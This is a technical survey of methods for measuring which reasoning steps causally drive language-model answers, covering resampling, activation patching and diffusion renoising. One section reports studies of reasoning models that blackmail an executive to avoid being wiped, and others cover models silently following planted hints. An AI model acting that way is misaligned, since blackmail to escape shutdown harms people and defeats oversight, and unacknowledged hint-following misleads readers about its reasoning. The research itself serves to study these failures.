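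Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) add in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that the divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made the answer more or less likely. It can also grow because of shifts among irrelevant answers. They instead use the advantage, which is the change in the probability of a given answer, and estimate it from 50 rollouts per step.

### Plans matter more than calculations

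Resampling reveals nothing about a problem that the model always solves, because every rollout ends the same way. Bogdan and colleagues therefore ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems and chose 10 that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analyzed one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that reverse an earlier step, had higher importance than sentences that recall a fact or do a calculation. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same pattern.

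An older test ranks the sentences differently. It interrupts the model after each sentence, adds "Therefore, the final answer is", and checks how the forced answer changes. By this measure calculations matter most, because the answer first appears in them. But a calculation may follow almost automatically from a plan several sentences earlier. In the base-16 problem, resampling shows a large jump in accuracy at sentence 13, which proposes converting to decimal. The forced-answer test misses this jump because the model hasn't converted anything yet.

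Bogdan and colleagues also measured how sentences affect later ones. In a trace about counting the digits on page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of a full recheck by 0.32.

Few steps have a large effect, and it is hard to tell which ones do from their wording. Du and colleagues found that only 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, with its extended thinking mode off, changed the chance of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, a sentence suggesting an error in the problem setup had no effect, but a later one suggesting an error in the coordinates of point A raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text, the best model's score was one-ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the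 measurements.

### Removing an idea that keeps coming back

Redrawing one sentence doesn't remove an idea if the model writes the same idea two sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a blackmail scenario devised by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. The model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. It learns from the emails that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair.

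Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts for every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labeled each sentence by its function, such as planning, identifying leverage or self-preservation.

They measured how persistent an idea is by removing it repeatedly. If a similar sentence appeared later in a rollout, they cut the text there and resampled from that point. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes until no similar sentence appears. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after roughly one to four rounds.

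A second score, called counterfactual++ importance, uses only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

All types of sentence looked about equally important under the ordinary score, but under the new one plans looked more important than the rest, and self-preservation sentences scored between about 0.001 and 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about 4 percentage points. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect on blackmail. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences justify a decision that has other causes, though they call this a null finding and not definitive evidence about whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

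### Does a small effect rule out the stated reason?

That caution is warranted, because a motive can drive an action even if the sentence stating it has no measurable effect.

The motive may remain even after "My primary goal is survival" is removed. The model can still read about the wipe in the emails, and many plans imply a goal of survival. For example, one planning sentence that Macar and colleagues cite is a plan to expose the affair "unless he cancels the wipe", which has the same purpose without the removed sentence. Changing the emails so that the model faces no shutdown would test the motive more directly.

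Du and colleagues describe the same problem in logic puzzles. A step that works out part of a formula may be necessary for the answer, but if a capable model always gets it right when the step is redrawn, the step's advantage is zero. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on single steps gave mostly negative results, so the experiments used groups of steps instead.

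The cause of a behavior may also never appear in the reasoning text. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied how a suggestion in the prompt changes a model's reasoning when the model doesn't acknowledge the suggestion. Much of the influence passed through internal activations at the question and at filler tokens, and deleting sentences would not remove that part of it.

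Errors by the judge are a smaller concern. If it mislabeled 10% of blackmail outcomes and 10% of the others at random, a true difference of 0.30 would shrink to 0.24, which is still easy to see. The similarity measure is more worrying because a sentence that expresses the wish to survive in unfamiliar words could count as dissimilar. The idea would then remain in rollouts that are supposed to lack it.

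#### Selecting rollouts by what the model writes later

The filter in the ordinary score is harmless because it selects rollouts by the redrawn sentence, which the sampler picks at random given the history. The ++ score selects them by everything the model writes afterward, and the course of the run influences that text.

Suppose the coding agent starts each run with the remark "something could go wrong". The remark has no effect, but if an experimenter removes it, the agent writes it later whenever it decides to run the tests. The runs in which the agent never writes the remark again are therefore exactly the ones without tests. They succeed 71.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% for all runs, so the remark appears to lower the success rate.

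This bias probably inflates the score for plans. A model that never writes anything resembling a blackmail plan is unlikely to commit blackmail, whatever effect the one planning sentence the experimenter removed had. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way. If models mention survival mostly in rollouts that are heading for blackmail, the bias would make those sentences look more important. It could still cancel a real effect, for example if the rollouts that never mention survival are short ones in which the model goes straight to the threat.

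An experimenter can avoid the selection by resampling each sentence that expresses the idea as soon as it appears, and keeping every run. This measures the effect of changing the policy to one that never expresses the idea. The resilience procedure is already close to this method.

The blackmail result therefore supports only the conclusion that, in this scenario, explicit statements about survival added little to what the prompt and the rest of the text already contained. The threat of being wiped may still have contributed to the blackmail.

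### Replacements the model would write itself

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new sentence at that point in its reasoning, and off-policy otherwise. They tried to discourage blackmail and the leaking of private information by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences or conveyed similar ideas. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other models or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy versions, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

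Off-policy insertions changed the final decision very little, while on-policy ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the harmful behavior. In the blackmail traces, the models ignored 24–28% of the off-policy insertions and 11% of the on-policy ones.

Off-policy insertions changed the plan in the lines that followed in 62–65% of cases, almost as often as on-policy ones (67%), so the difference isn't simply that models ignore text they didn't write. The models seem to have reacted to the insertions and then returned to their earlier plan. In mathematics problems, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than resampled ones (65% versus 55%).

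The resampled sentences are also more specific than the handwritten ones, which may explain part of their larger effect. A resampled "However, that's speculative" comments on the idea the model has just proposed, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. Using the model's token probabilities to help choose insertions did not eliminate the difference in effect, so the likelihood of the words alone doesn't explain it.

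On-policy edits are the right choice for learning how the model's own sentences affect its decisions, but they work only if the model sometimes writes the sentence being tested (the positivity condition again). To predict what happens when a person or a monitoring program inserts a warning, an experimenter should insert that same warning, even if the model would be unlikely to write it.

### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

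Models often follow a hint without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions, with and without a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each version 100 times and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

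They then copied the first sentence of that trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. In these runs the hint can influence the answer only through the copied text.

The more text Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint.

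The rise itself is weak evidence, because the experiment used only traces that ended in the hinted answer. In such traces, the chance of that answer tends to rise toward 1 by the end, with or without a hint. Copying traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. The gradual shape is more informative, because a single decisive error would have produced a jump.

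Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 everyday moral disputes with a strong hint in the prompt, and left the hint there while resampling. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. Only 15% of its responses contained a step that lastingly changed the chance of the final answer by at least 0.1, compared with 58% without the hint. The hint had usually settled the answer before the model wrote its first sentence, so the reasoning had little left to change. The same reasoning text might still have persuaded the model if the hint had been removed from the prompt, which is what the copying experiment measures.

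### How a name changes the assessment of a resume

Macar and colleagues studied bias in hiring with a form of resampling that needs less compute. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Only the name on each resume changed, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. For eight resumes on which the model's decisions varied, the researchers generated 500 traces per name and resampled only once from each sentence. One rollout gives almost no information about a single sentence, so they grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per resume and averaged within each cluster.

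The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because it framed the decision as whether to interview the candidate, not whether to hire him. Noting that a candidate was bilingual lowered the chance by 5.9 points. Macar and colleagues say that calling a candidate overqualified counted against the candidate, but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance for four of the eight resumes. A sentence's effect is relative to what the model would otherwise have written at that point, which may have been worse for the candidate.

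The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already determined it. Ranking sentences by how often they accompany rejections would have put this one at the top.

Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to have a more favorable effect (a correlation of 0.25), which fits the direction of the difference in interview rates. A separate regression attributed 77.5% of the name's effect to which kinds of sentence appeared. That figure is less reliable than the resampling results because the regression uses only data on which sentences occurred, so the estimate can include sentences that reflect a decision without influencing it.

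### Swapping the reasoning of a robot

Some robots also write out their reasoning before they move. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that repeatedly takes in a camera image and an instruction, writes a short text and then outputs ten movements. The ten simulated tabletop tasks they used all take place in the same scene, so the image alone doesn't reveal what the robot should do.

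Their edit replaces each object's name with another, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the instruction, the reasoning or both, with 600 runs per condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 97.3% |
| correct | objects swapped at every round | 76.5% |
| objects swapped | written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
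| objects swapped | written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last condition, the correct instruction could affect the movements only through the reasoning text. Supplying that text raised success by 47.8 points over the third condition, with improvement on all ten tasks. The reasoning therefore influences the movements and does not just describe the scene.

When the instruction was correct, swapping the objects in the reasoning lowered the score by only 20.8 points. The reasoning matters more when the instruction is wrong because a correct instruction can partly compensate for errors in the reasoning, and vice versa. An experimenter who edited the reasoning only under correct instructions would have underestimated its importance.

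Before the decisive runs, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. The gap was 38.0 points. The wrong instruction may have influenced the movements directly, or its conflict with the correct reasoning may have disrupted the model's behavior. Their method of inserting text also duplicated the markers around the reasoning, and they checked the effect of this duplication on only one movement.

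Trinh and colleagues examined five runs in which the instruction to turn on the stove was correct but the reasoning named another object. The robot succeeded in the three runs where that object wasn't in the scene. In the two failures, the object was the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot headed for it. The results come from one model in simulation. The same swap lowered the success rate by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks, where more of the goal is clear from the image.

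### When does the model settle on an answer?

Several studies from 2026 try to find the point after which the remaining reasoning no longer matters. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the largest single increase in the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest and came after 43–68% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the type of problem. In gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, it came after 13–23%.

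Forcing an answer partway through a run shows what answer the model can give at that point, while rollouts measure how likely it is to eventually reach the correct one. If a model always solves a certain problem, its success is assured from the first sentence, but it may be unable to give the answer until it has finished calculating. Du and colleagues found that, with its thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onward in 61% of the responses they examined. With thinking off, the figure was 24%.

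Forced answers can also change back at later stopping points. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore checks separately whether an answer is correct when first available and whether it stays correct at every later stopping point. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) uses a similar standard of stability. It found that in 33.8% of the wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images, the wrong option was ahead by the middle of the reasoning and stayed ahead.

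Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated from internal activations when each of nine models had settled on the correct answer. They compared this estimate with whether the answer had appeared in the text, and the two agreed at only 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% occurred at steps where the internal signal had stopped changing but the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

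Li and colleagues also found that accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut a trace at one of these steps than when they cut it at a random step. This may be because these steps come later than random ones, so the shortened trace contains more of the reasoning.

Scalena and colleagues altered numbers on either side of their boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because they removed all later text in the first case but kept the intact earlier text in the second. The later text still affects the answer, which changed in 28% of runs when they altered half of the numbers after the boundary.

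Neither test let the model continue reasoning after the change, so it could not notice and correct an altered number. Holding later text fixed can also hide the influence of earlier text. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long passage of thinking, then a shorter explanation and then the answer. When they randomized the thinking but kept the explanation, accuracy on addition problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.4%. When they randomized the explanation instead, it fell to 27.8%. They conclude that the thinking does not cause the answer, but they measured only its direct effect, not any effect it has through the explanation, which the model normally writes after reading its thinking.

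## Effects within a fixed text and inside the network

Researchers can also keep the later text of a finished trace fixed, as Fu and colleagues kept the explanation, then change something earlier and measure how the probability of the later text changes. One pass of the model over the altered text is enough to measure the effect on every later sentence, without random error from sampling.

The drawback is that all the text in between stays fixed, so the score measures a controlled direct effect. Suppose the coding agent skips the documentation, sees an error and runs the tests. If the experimenter changes "skips" to "reads" but leaves the error in the text, the chance of testing is still 0.8. The first decision therefore scores zero, although reading the documentation makes testing less common overall. The error message scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = 1.39.

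Holding the text fixed also excludes anything new that the model would have written in response to the change. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered traces partway through and let the models continue. Inserting random text often made the remaining reasoning more than 50% longer, while paraphrasing the earlier reasoning made it about 60% shorter in most models. Measuring accuracy alone could also miss these reactions.

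### Removing one unit at a time

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, present a fixed-text method called AttriCoT. They call its results local because they explain one specific trace and not the range of traces that the model might have written. The method splits the prompt into S units and the output into T units, which in their experiments are mostly passages between blank lines. Each output unit yₜ then gets an equation:

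mean log P(yₜ | earlier text) = Σₛ αₛₜ · I(xₛ) + Σ_{τ<t} β_{τt} · I(y_τ) + γₜ + uₜ

The left side is the log probability of the unit's tokens, averaged over the tokens. Each I is 1 if an earlier unit is present and 0 if it is missing, γₜ is a constant and uₜ is an error term. The coefficients α and β are the influences of prompt units and earlier output units. To estimate them, AttriCoT does the following:

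1. Remove one unit and leave the rest of the text as it is.
2. Run the model on the shortened text and record the mean log probability of each remaining output unit.
3. Repeat this for every unit, then fit the equations by linear regression.

The result is a matrix of influences between all pairs of units, which takes S + T forward passes to compute, plus one for the original text. Scoring a trace of 144 sentences by resampling takes about 14,400 rollouts, each of which may be thousands of tokens long.

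In this default version, each regression equation has as many unknowns as distinct measurements, so it fits perfectly and can't be used to test whether influences add up. Each coefficient is the drop in mean log probability when the corresponding earlier unit is missing. For example, if a unit's tokens have a mean log probability of −0.2 with an earlier unit in place and −0.9 without it, the earlier unit's influence is 0.7.

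The effects of removing separate units often don't add up. If a trace states a fact twice, removing either statement may change nothing, in which case both score near zero even if the conclusion depends on having one of them. Reasoning models restate things frequently. A second version of AttriCoT also removes randomly chosen pairs of units, as many pairs as there are units. With 100 units, it samples 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so a given pair of duplicates has about a 2% chance of being included. Even if it is included, the linear equation has no term for the interaction between the two statements. Wei and colleagues acknowledge both the linear form and the removal of single units as limitations.

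#### How well the scores predict further deletions

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each output unit, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units in order of score and measured how far the output unit's log probability fell, since a good ranking should make it fall quickly.

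The main comparison was with a masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which also removes one sentence at a time but measures the change in the whole distribution over next tokens. AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the two methods were almost equal in the other, Qwen3-8B on the ZebraLogic logic puzzles. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT led the better version of the masking method by between 3% and 19%. Asking a language model to rank the units worked much worse.

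The test favors AttriCoT because it scores methods by the same quantity AttriCoT measures, the fall in the probability of the written text after deletions. It shows that the effects of single deletions predict the effects of larger ones. It doesn't show that the answer would change if the model had written something else in place of a high-scoring unit.

Deleting a unit can leave a text that the model would rarely write or read, for example when the unit introduces the symbol x and the next one uses it. The fall in probability may then reflect the broken text as well as the missing information. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* rejected deleting an agent's steps for this reason. Replacing the unit with another that the model might have written would help, but the fixed text after it might then contradict the replacement.

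The matrices suggest that a trace's output units depend heavily on the prompt at the start, less as the reasoning develops, and more again somewhere between the middle and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models return to the question to check an answer they have reached, but this explanation has not yet been tested.

### One response under two prompts

The same approach can measure the effect of a prompt. Im and colleagues give a model the same response under two prompts and compare its next-token distributions at every position, a method they call a behavioral counterfactual. Both prompts described a moral dispute and asked whether the author was in the wrong, but one added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

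This sentence lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5% and that of Gemma-4-E4B-it from 76.2% to 72.6%. Among 500 responses from each model, a keyword search and manual check found that 113 from DeepSeek and 4 from Gemma mentioned the suggestion.

Any two sampled responses differ in wording, so comparing them would reveal little. Holding the response fixed makes small shifts measurable, and these can add up. For responses sampled under one prompt, the KL divergences at all positions sum, on average, to the KL divergence between the two prompts' distributions over whole responses. A divergence of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens gives a total of 1, which is large. This fits the gradual influence of hints that Macar and colleagues found. But the total includes wording changes that never affect the answer, so it is only an upper limit on the divergence between the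 answer distributions.

To find where in the network the suggestion acts, Im and colleagues trained a small extra network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the model would behave under one prompt as it would under the other. For the DeepSeek model, these edits removed 47.8% of the divergence. Another extra network, trained to reproduce the other prompt's activations, matched them more closely but removed only 20.4% of the divergence.

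The edits show what could produce the shift, but not what normally does, so Im and colleagues used them only to choose which tokens to patch with real activations. In one dispute, a passenger had complained in front of the flight attendants about a delay. Undoing the suggestion at a single indentation token made Gemma more likely to call the attendants' "behavior" poor, rather than their "service".

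Patching the question and the filler tokens together removed 16.2% of the divergence in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model, several times more than patching random tokens. That leaves more than 80% unexplained in each model. Some of this remainder may come from the suggestion, which later layers can still attend to in the prompt.

### Patching a step that the model has stated

Activation patching can also test whether a model uses a step it has written down. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two Qwen3 models lists of facts about made-up names, in the form "The r of X is Y". For each question, the models had to follow a chain of 2 to 6 facts and write the name they reached at each step.

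For each step, the researchers changed one fact so that the step led to a different name and then to a different final answer, which they could work out in advance. They ran the model on the changed facts and saved its activations at the tokens where it wrote the new name. Then they returned to the original run, stopped just after the original name, replaced that name's activations at one layer with the saved ones, and let the model continue with the original name still in the text.

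They counted a step as carrying the answer only if the model ended with the predicted answer. This test is stricter than the one in *Bypassing the Rationale*, which measures how much patching reasoning tokens lowers performance compared with control patches. A drop in performance shows that the tokens affect performance, but not that their content influences the answer.

| Change made in Qwen3-4B's run | Runs that end with the predicted answer |
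|---|---|
| activations of the stated step, at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| the same activations inserted at a random place | 11.3% |
| activations of the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| activations changed after the model has answered | 0% |
| text of the stated step | 88.2% |

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the usual test, editing text, overstates how much models rely on their stated steps. When they matched the two tests item by item, the gap was 11.4 percentage points. It was 20.2 points for chains of two facts and 6.6 for chains of six.

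But editing the text replaces the name at every layer, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where it can still affect later tokens. Patching also sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the written steps, since even patching the underlying fact gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time. If 83% is the most that patching can achieve, nearly half of the gap comes from the method. Both tests let the model rewrite its later steps, so each measures the total effect of its own intervention. Text editing is better for estimating what would have happened if the model had written another name, and patching is better for testing whether the answer draws on the activations at that position and layer.

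The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its stated steps. Patching worked for 68.4% of steps in chains of two facts but only 29.7% in chains of six, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane read as a sign that its written steps become decorative on harder problems. But its text-editing score was always 9 to 19 points higher than its patching score, so that score must also have fallen, from at least 77% to at most 49%. A simpler explanation for much of the decline is that the small model makes mistakes when it has to follow a changed name through several more facts. It completed only 120 of the 250 original problems correctly and in the right format, compared with 224 for the larger model.

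#### Features shared by two ways of answering

Another approach compares a model's activations when it answers directly with its activations when it reasons first. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found the features active at the answer position in both cases, removed them from the direct run, and measured how much the answer's probability fell.

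Across five models and four datasets, the amount of overlap poorly predicted this fall. High overlap made a large fall only 8% more likely than usual. Removing the same number of other features had almost no effect, so the shared features matter for the answer. But the study used only questions that both runs answered the same way, and some of the shared features may represent that answer. Their importance would then be little evidence that the written reasoning helped to produce it.

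### Reasoning steps that nobody can read

Some models reason in vectors instead of text. In Coconut, the model's final hidden state, the vector it would normally use to compute the next token, becomes the next input. A related method, CODI, trains a model to reason in vectors while matching some of the hidden states of a model that reasons in text. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that the loss in such training applies only to the visible text, such as the answer, so nothing directly specifies what each vector should contain.

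An experimenter can overwrite a vector, though not reword it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* replaced one of six vectors with zeros, recomputed the later ones and checked whether the answer changed. This gives the total effect of the replacement. The model samples no tokens between the vectors, so if it also decodes its answer deterministically, one rerun per problem is enough.

On GSM8K, zeroing a single vector changed 10–20% of the answers or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect also depended on the vector's position, and in several models it was largest in the middle of the sequence. Stopping the reasoning early showed a similar difference between the datasets. Models needed only the first few vectors for most of the commonsense questions they could solve, but they needed all six for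 some arithmetic problems.

The study then measured how a change at one step affects the distribution over the correct answer's tokens at each later step. In models that reason in text, most of the influence went to the next step. In Coconut and CODI, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early vector directly to the last one. The comparison is uneven because a vector is the whole of a latent step, while the researchers represented a written step by the hidden state at its final token, even though most of the step's content is in earlier tokens.

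They also measured when the models settle on an answer to a yes-or-no question, and two methods gave different results. When they scored the two answers in the model's usual format, one appeared to be ahead from early on. A separate readout of the vectors showed considerable support for both answers until the last step.

Coconut's vectors may also matter less than their name, "thoughts", suggests. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tests whether a chess model trained this way uses the vectors during play, and argues that its trained weights matter more. Accuracy alone can't rule this out, because training a model to reason in vectors also changes its weights.

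### Can an intervention change the mechanism it is meant to reveal?

All of these experiments assume that a model responds to a changed step in the way it normally uses that step. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, challenge this assumption with a simple task, in which GPT-OSS-20B adds two three-digit numbers in writing. One of their 256 traces contains the line

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541

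They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641. The model gave the changed result in only 21.1% of traces for this step, and the average over all the steps they tested was 39.3%. But when they changed both copies of 511, the model followed the change every time, so the low rates probably don't mean that it largely ignores its own arithmetic.

Kang and colleagues argue that the model detects the conflict between the two copies and stops relying on the altered one. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns during ordinary additions and forced them on the altered traces. The share of changed results rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. Forcing attention patterns from other altered traces gave 14.7%, so freezing the attention does not by itself make the model follow the change.

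Patching the altered number at layers 5 to 19 usually changed the result, while patching it earlier or later usually did not. Kang and colleagues suggest that early layers check for inconsistencies, and that a patch in the middle layers comes too late for that check. They conclude that an intervention may not reveal what the model does in an ordinary run.

One reply is that the mechanism, in the sense of a structural causal model, has not changed. The weights are the same, and the rule that produces 541 takes both copies of 511 and the original numbers as inputs. It uses the copies when they agree and tends to rely on something else when they don't. On this view, the mistake is treating two redundant inputs as one. The single edit measured a real effect, that of one copy with the other held fixed, but this is a poor measure of how much the model uses the sum.

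This reply supports the causal framework, but not every conclusion researchers draw with it. In ordinary runs the two copies almost always agree, so an experiment that makes them disagree shows a part of the rule that the model seldom uses. The same concern applies to activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods produce activations outside the model's normal range. It argues that this is sometimes harmless and sometimes misleading, depending on the network and the claim the experiment is meant to support.

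*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews several proposed remedies: inserting activations from other real runs, choosing replacement values that distort the network as little as possible, and pulling altered activations back toward the normal range. Researchers still disagree about how often the problem matters. One group showed that a patch can succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway, and another questioned how common this is in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds test cases in which the misleading interventions are known, so researchers can check whether a method detects them.

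Another check is to repeat an experiment with different replacements. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compared zeros with averages and several kinds of random noise, and the same steps stood out each time. The pattern is therefore less likely to come from using zeros, but all six replacements are artificial, and a model might react to them in similar ways.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane advise treating text-editing scores as upper bounds on how much a model relies on its steps. In their lookup task, editing the text changed the answer more often than patching did. In the addition experiments, however, editing the text changed the answer less often than patching the middle layers did. Neither test reliably gives the higher score, so the lookup results don't support that advice as a general rule. The tasks may differ because a model can easily check a sum against the original numbers,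 while checking a made-up name requires another search through the facts.

Resampling avoids planted errors, but it can't replace this experiment if the model practically never writes 611 after 111 + 400 = 511.

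## When diffusion sampling decides a feature of the image

An experimenter can undo part of a diffusion model's run by adding noise to the finished image, and then let the model remove the noise again. This takes the place of resampling sentences in a reasoning trace, since the model produces no sentences.

In the symbols of the first section, adding noise to a clean image x₀ up to stage t gives

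xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

where z is pure noise. Theorists often let t run continuously and set ᾱₜ = e⁻²ᵗ, so that t = 0 is the clean image and its contribution shrinks by a factor of e⁻ᵗ. Generation starts at a large t and counts down. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, give a general form of the reverse process with an adjustable amount of randomness. With the noise schedule above, one short step of length h is

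x ← x + h · [x + (1 + γ²/2) · s(x, t)] + γ√h · z

The score s is the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest, and it equals the network's noise prediction divided by −√(1 − ᾱₜ). The number γ sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds at each step. The sampler is random at γ = √2, like DDPM, and deterministic at γ = 0, like DDIM. If the network is exact and the steps are short, every γ produces the same distribution of images.

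A renoising test adds noise to a finished image up to time t, runs the sampler from there, and checks whether a feature survives. A little noise changes only fine details, while a lot of noise leads to an unrelated image. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) studies a feature's critical window, the narrow range of t over which a feature such as "contains a cat" goes from almost always surviving to being no more common than in images sampled from scratch.

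### Two groups of images

The simplest case has two equally common groups of images. Each group is a Gaussian cloud with a spread of 1 in every direction, and its mean lies a distance R from the midpoint between the two means. Noising to time t leaves the spread at 1 but moves each mean to a distance Re⁻ᵗ from the midpoint, so the clouds overlap more as t grows.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, give the edges of the window for an allowed error η:

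upper edge: t = ln R + ln 2 + ln(1/η)

lower edge: t = ln R − ln ln(1/(2η²))

If an experimenter renoises images from one group to a point above the upper edge, the results are close to an even mixture of both groups. If the point is below the lower edge, the results are close to the original group. "Close" means that the probability of any event differs by at most about η between the two distributions.

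For an error of 10%, the upper edge is ln R + 3.00 and the lower edge is ln R − 1.36. However, the paper's own proof gives a different lower edge. It requires

(√2/2) · exp(−½R²e⁻²ᵗ) ≤ η

and solving this for t puts a factor of ½ in front of the double logarithm, which moves the lower edge to ln R − 0.68. The printed edge is still valid at this error level, but it makes the window 4.36 wide instead of 3.68.

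R cancels from the width in both versions. Doubling the distance between the means raises both edges by ln 2, or about 0.69, so the choice between distant groups happens earlier in the run but takes no longer. The number of pixels doesn't affect the width either.

These edges are bounds, and the real transition is sharper. In this example, the probability that renoising moves an image to the other group is exactly ½ · exp(−r²/2) · E[1/cosh(rz)], where r = Re⁻ᵗ and z is a standard normal variable.

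| Noise added up to t = | Chance that the image changes group |
|---|---|
| ln R − 1.36 | 0.007% |
| ln R − 0.68 | 3.6% |
| ln R | 22% |
| ln R + 0.70 | 40% |
| ln R + 3.00 | 49.9% |

The chance rises from 10% to 40% between ln R − 0.40 and ln R + 0.70, a range of only 1.1.

Data with structure at several scales have several windows. If R is 100 for two kinds of animal and 10 for two breeds of one kind, the windows are roughly 4.2 to 5.3 and 1.9 to 3.0, so the sampler determines the kind before the breed. R measures distance between arrays of numbers, not difference in meaning, so a large area of background can affect R more than the species of a small animal in front of it.

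The general theorem in *Blink of an eye* doesn't assume that the data form Gaussian clouds. If, at some noise level, noisy brown cats look almost the same as noisy cats in general, while noisy cats are still easy to tell from everything else, then renoising a brown cat to that level gives approximately a random cat. The theorem has no consequences if no such noise level exists. The earlier proof by Li and Chen assumed that the data consist of groups that each have a single peak, and its error bound grew with the number of dimensions.

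### The same test on text

The theorem also applies to language models that generate text from left to right. Deleting tokens from the end of a text corresponds to adding noise, and letting the model continue corresponds to removing it. A renoising test on text is therefore the resampling experiment from the earlier sections, without the filter for similar sentences.

Li and colleagues first checked the theory on a task with known decision points. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to fill in five blanks, beginning with "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship", then cut its answers off at different places and had it complete them again. The chance of getting the same answers jumped exactly at the tokens that determined each choice, such as the "P" of "Pirate".

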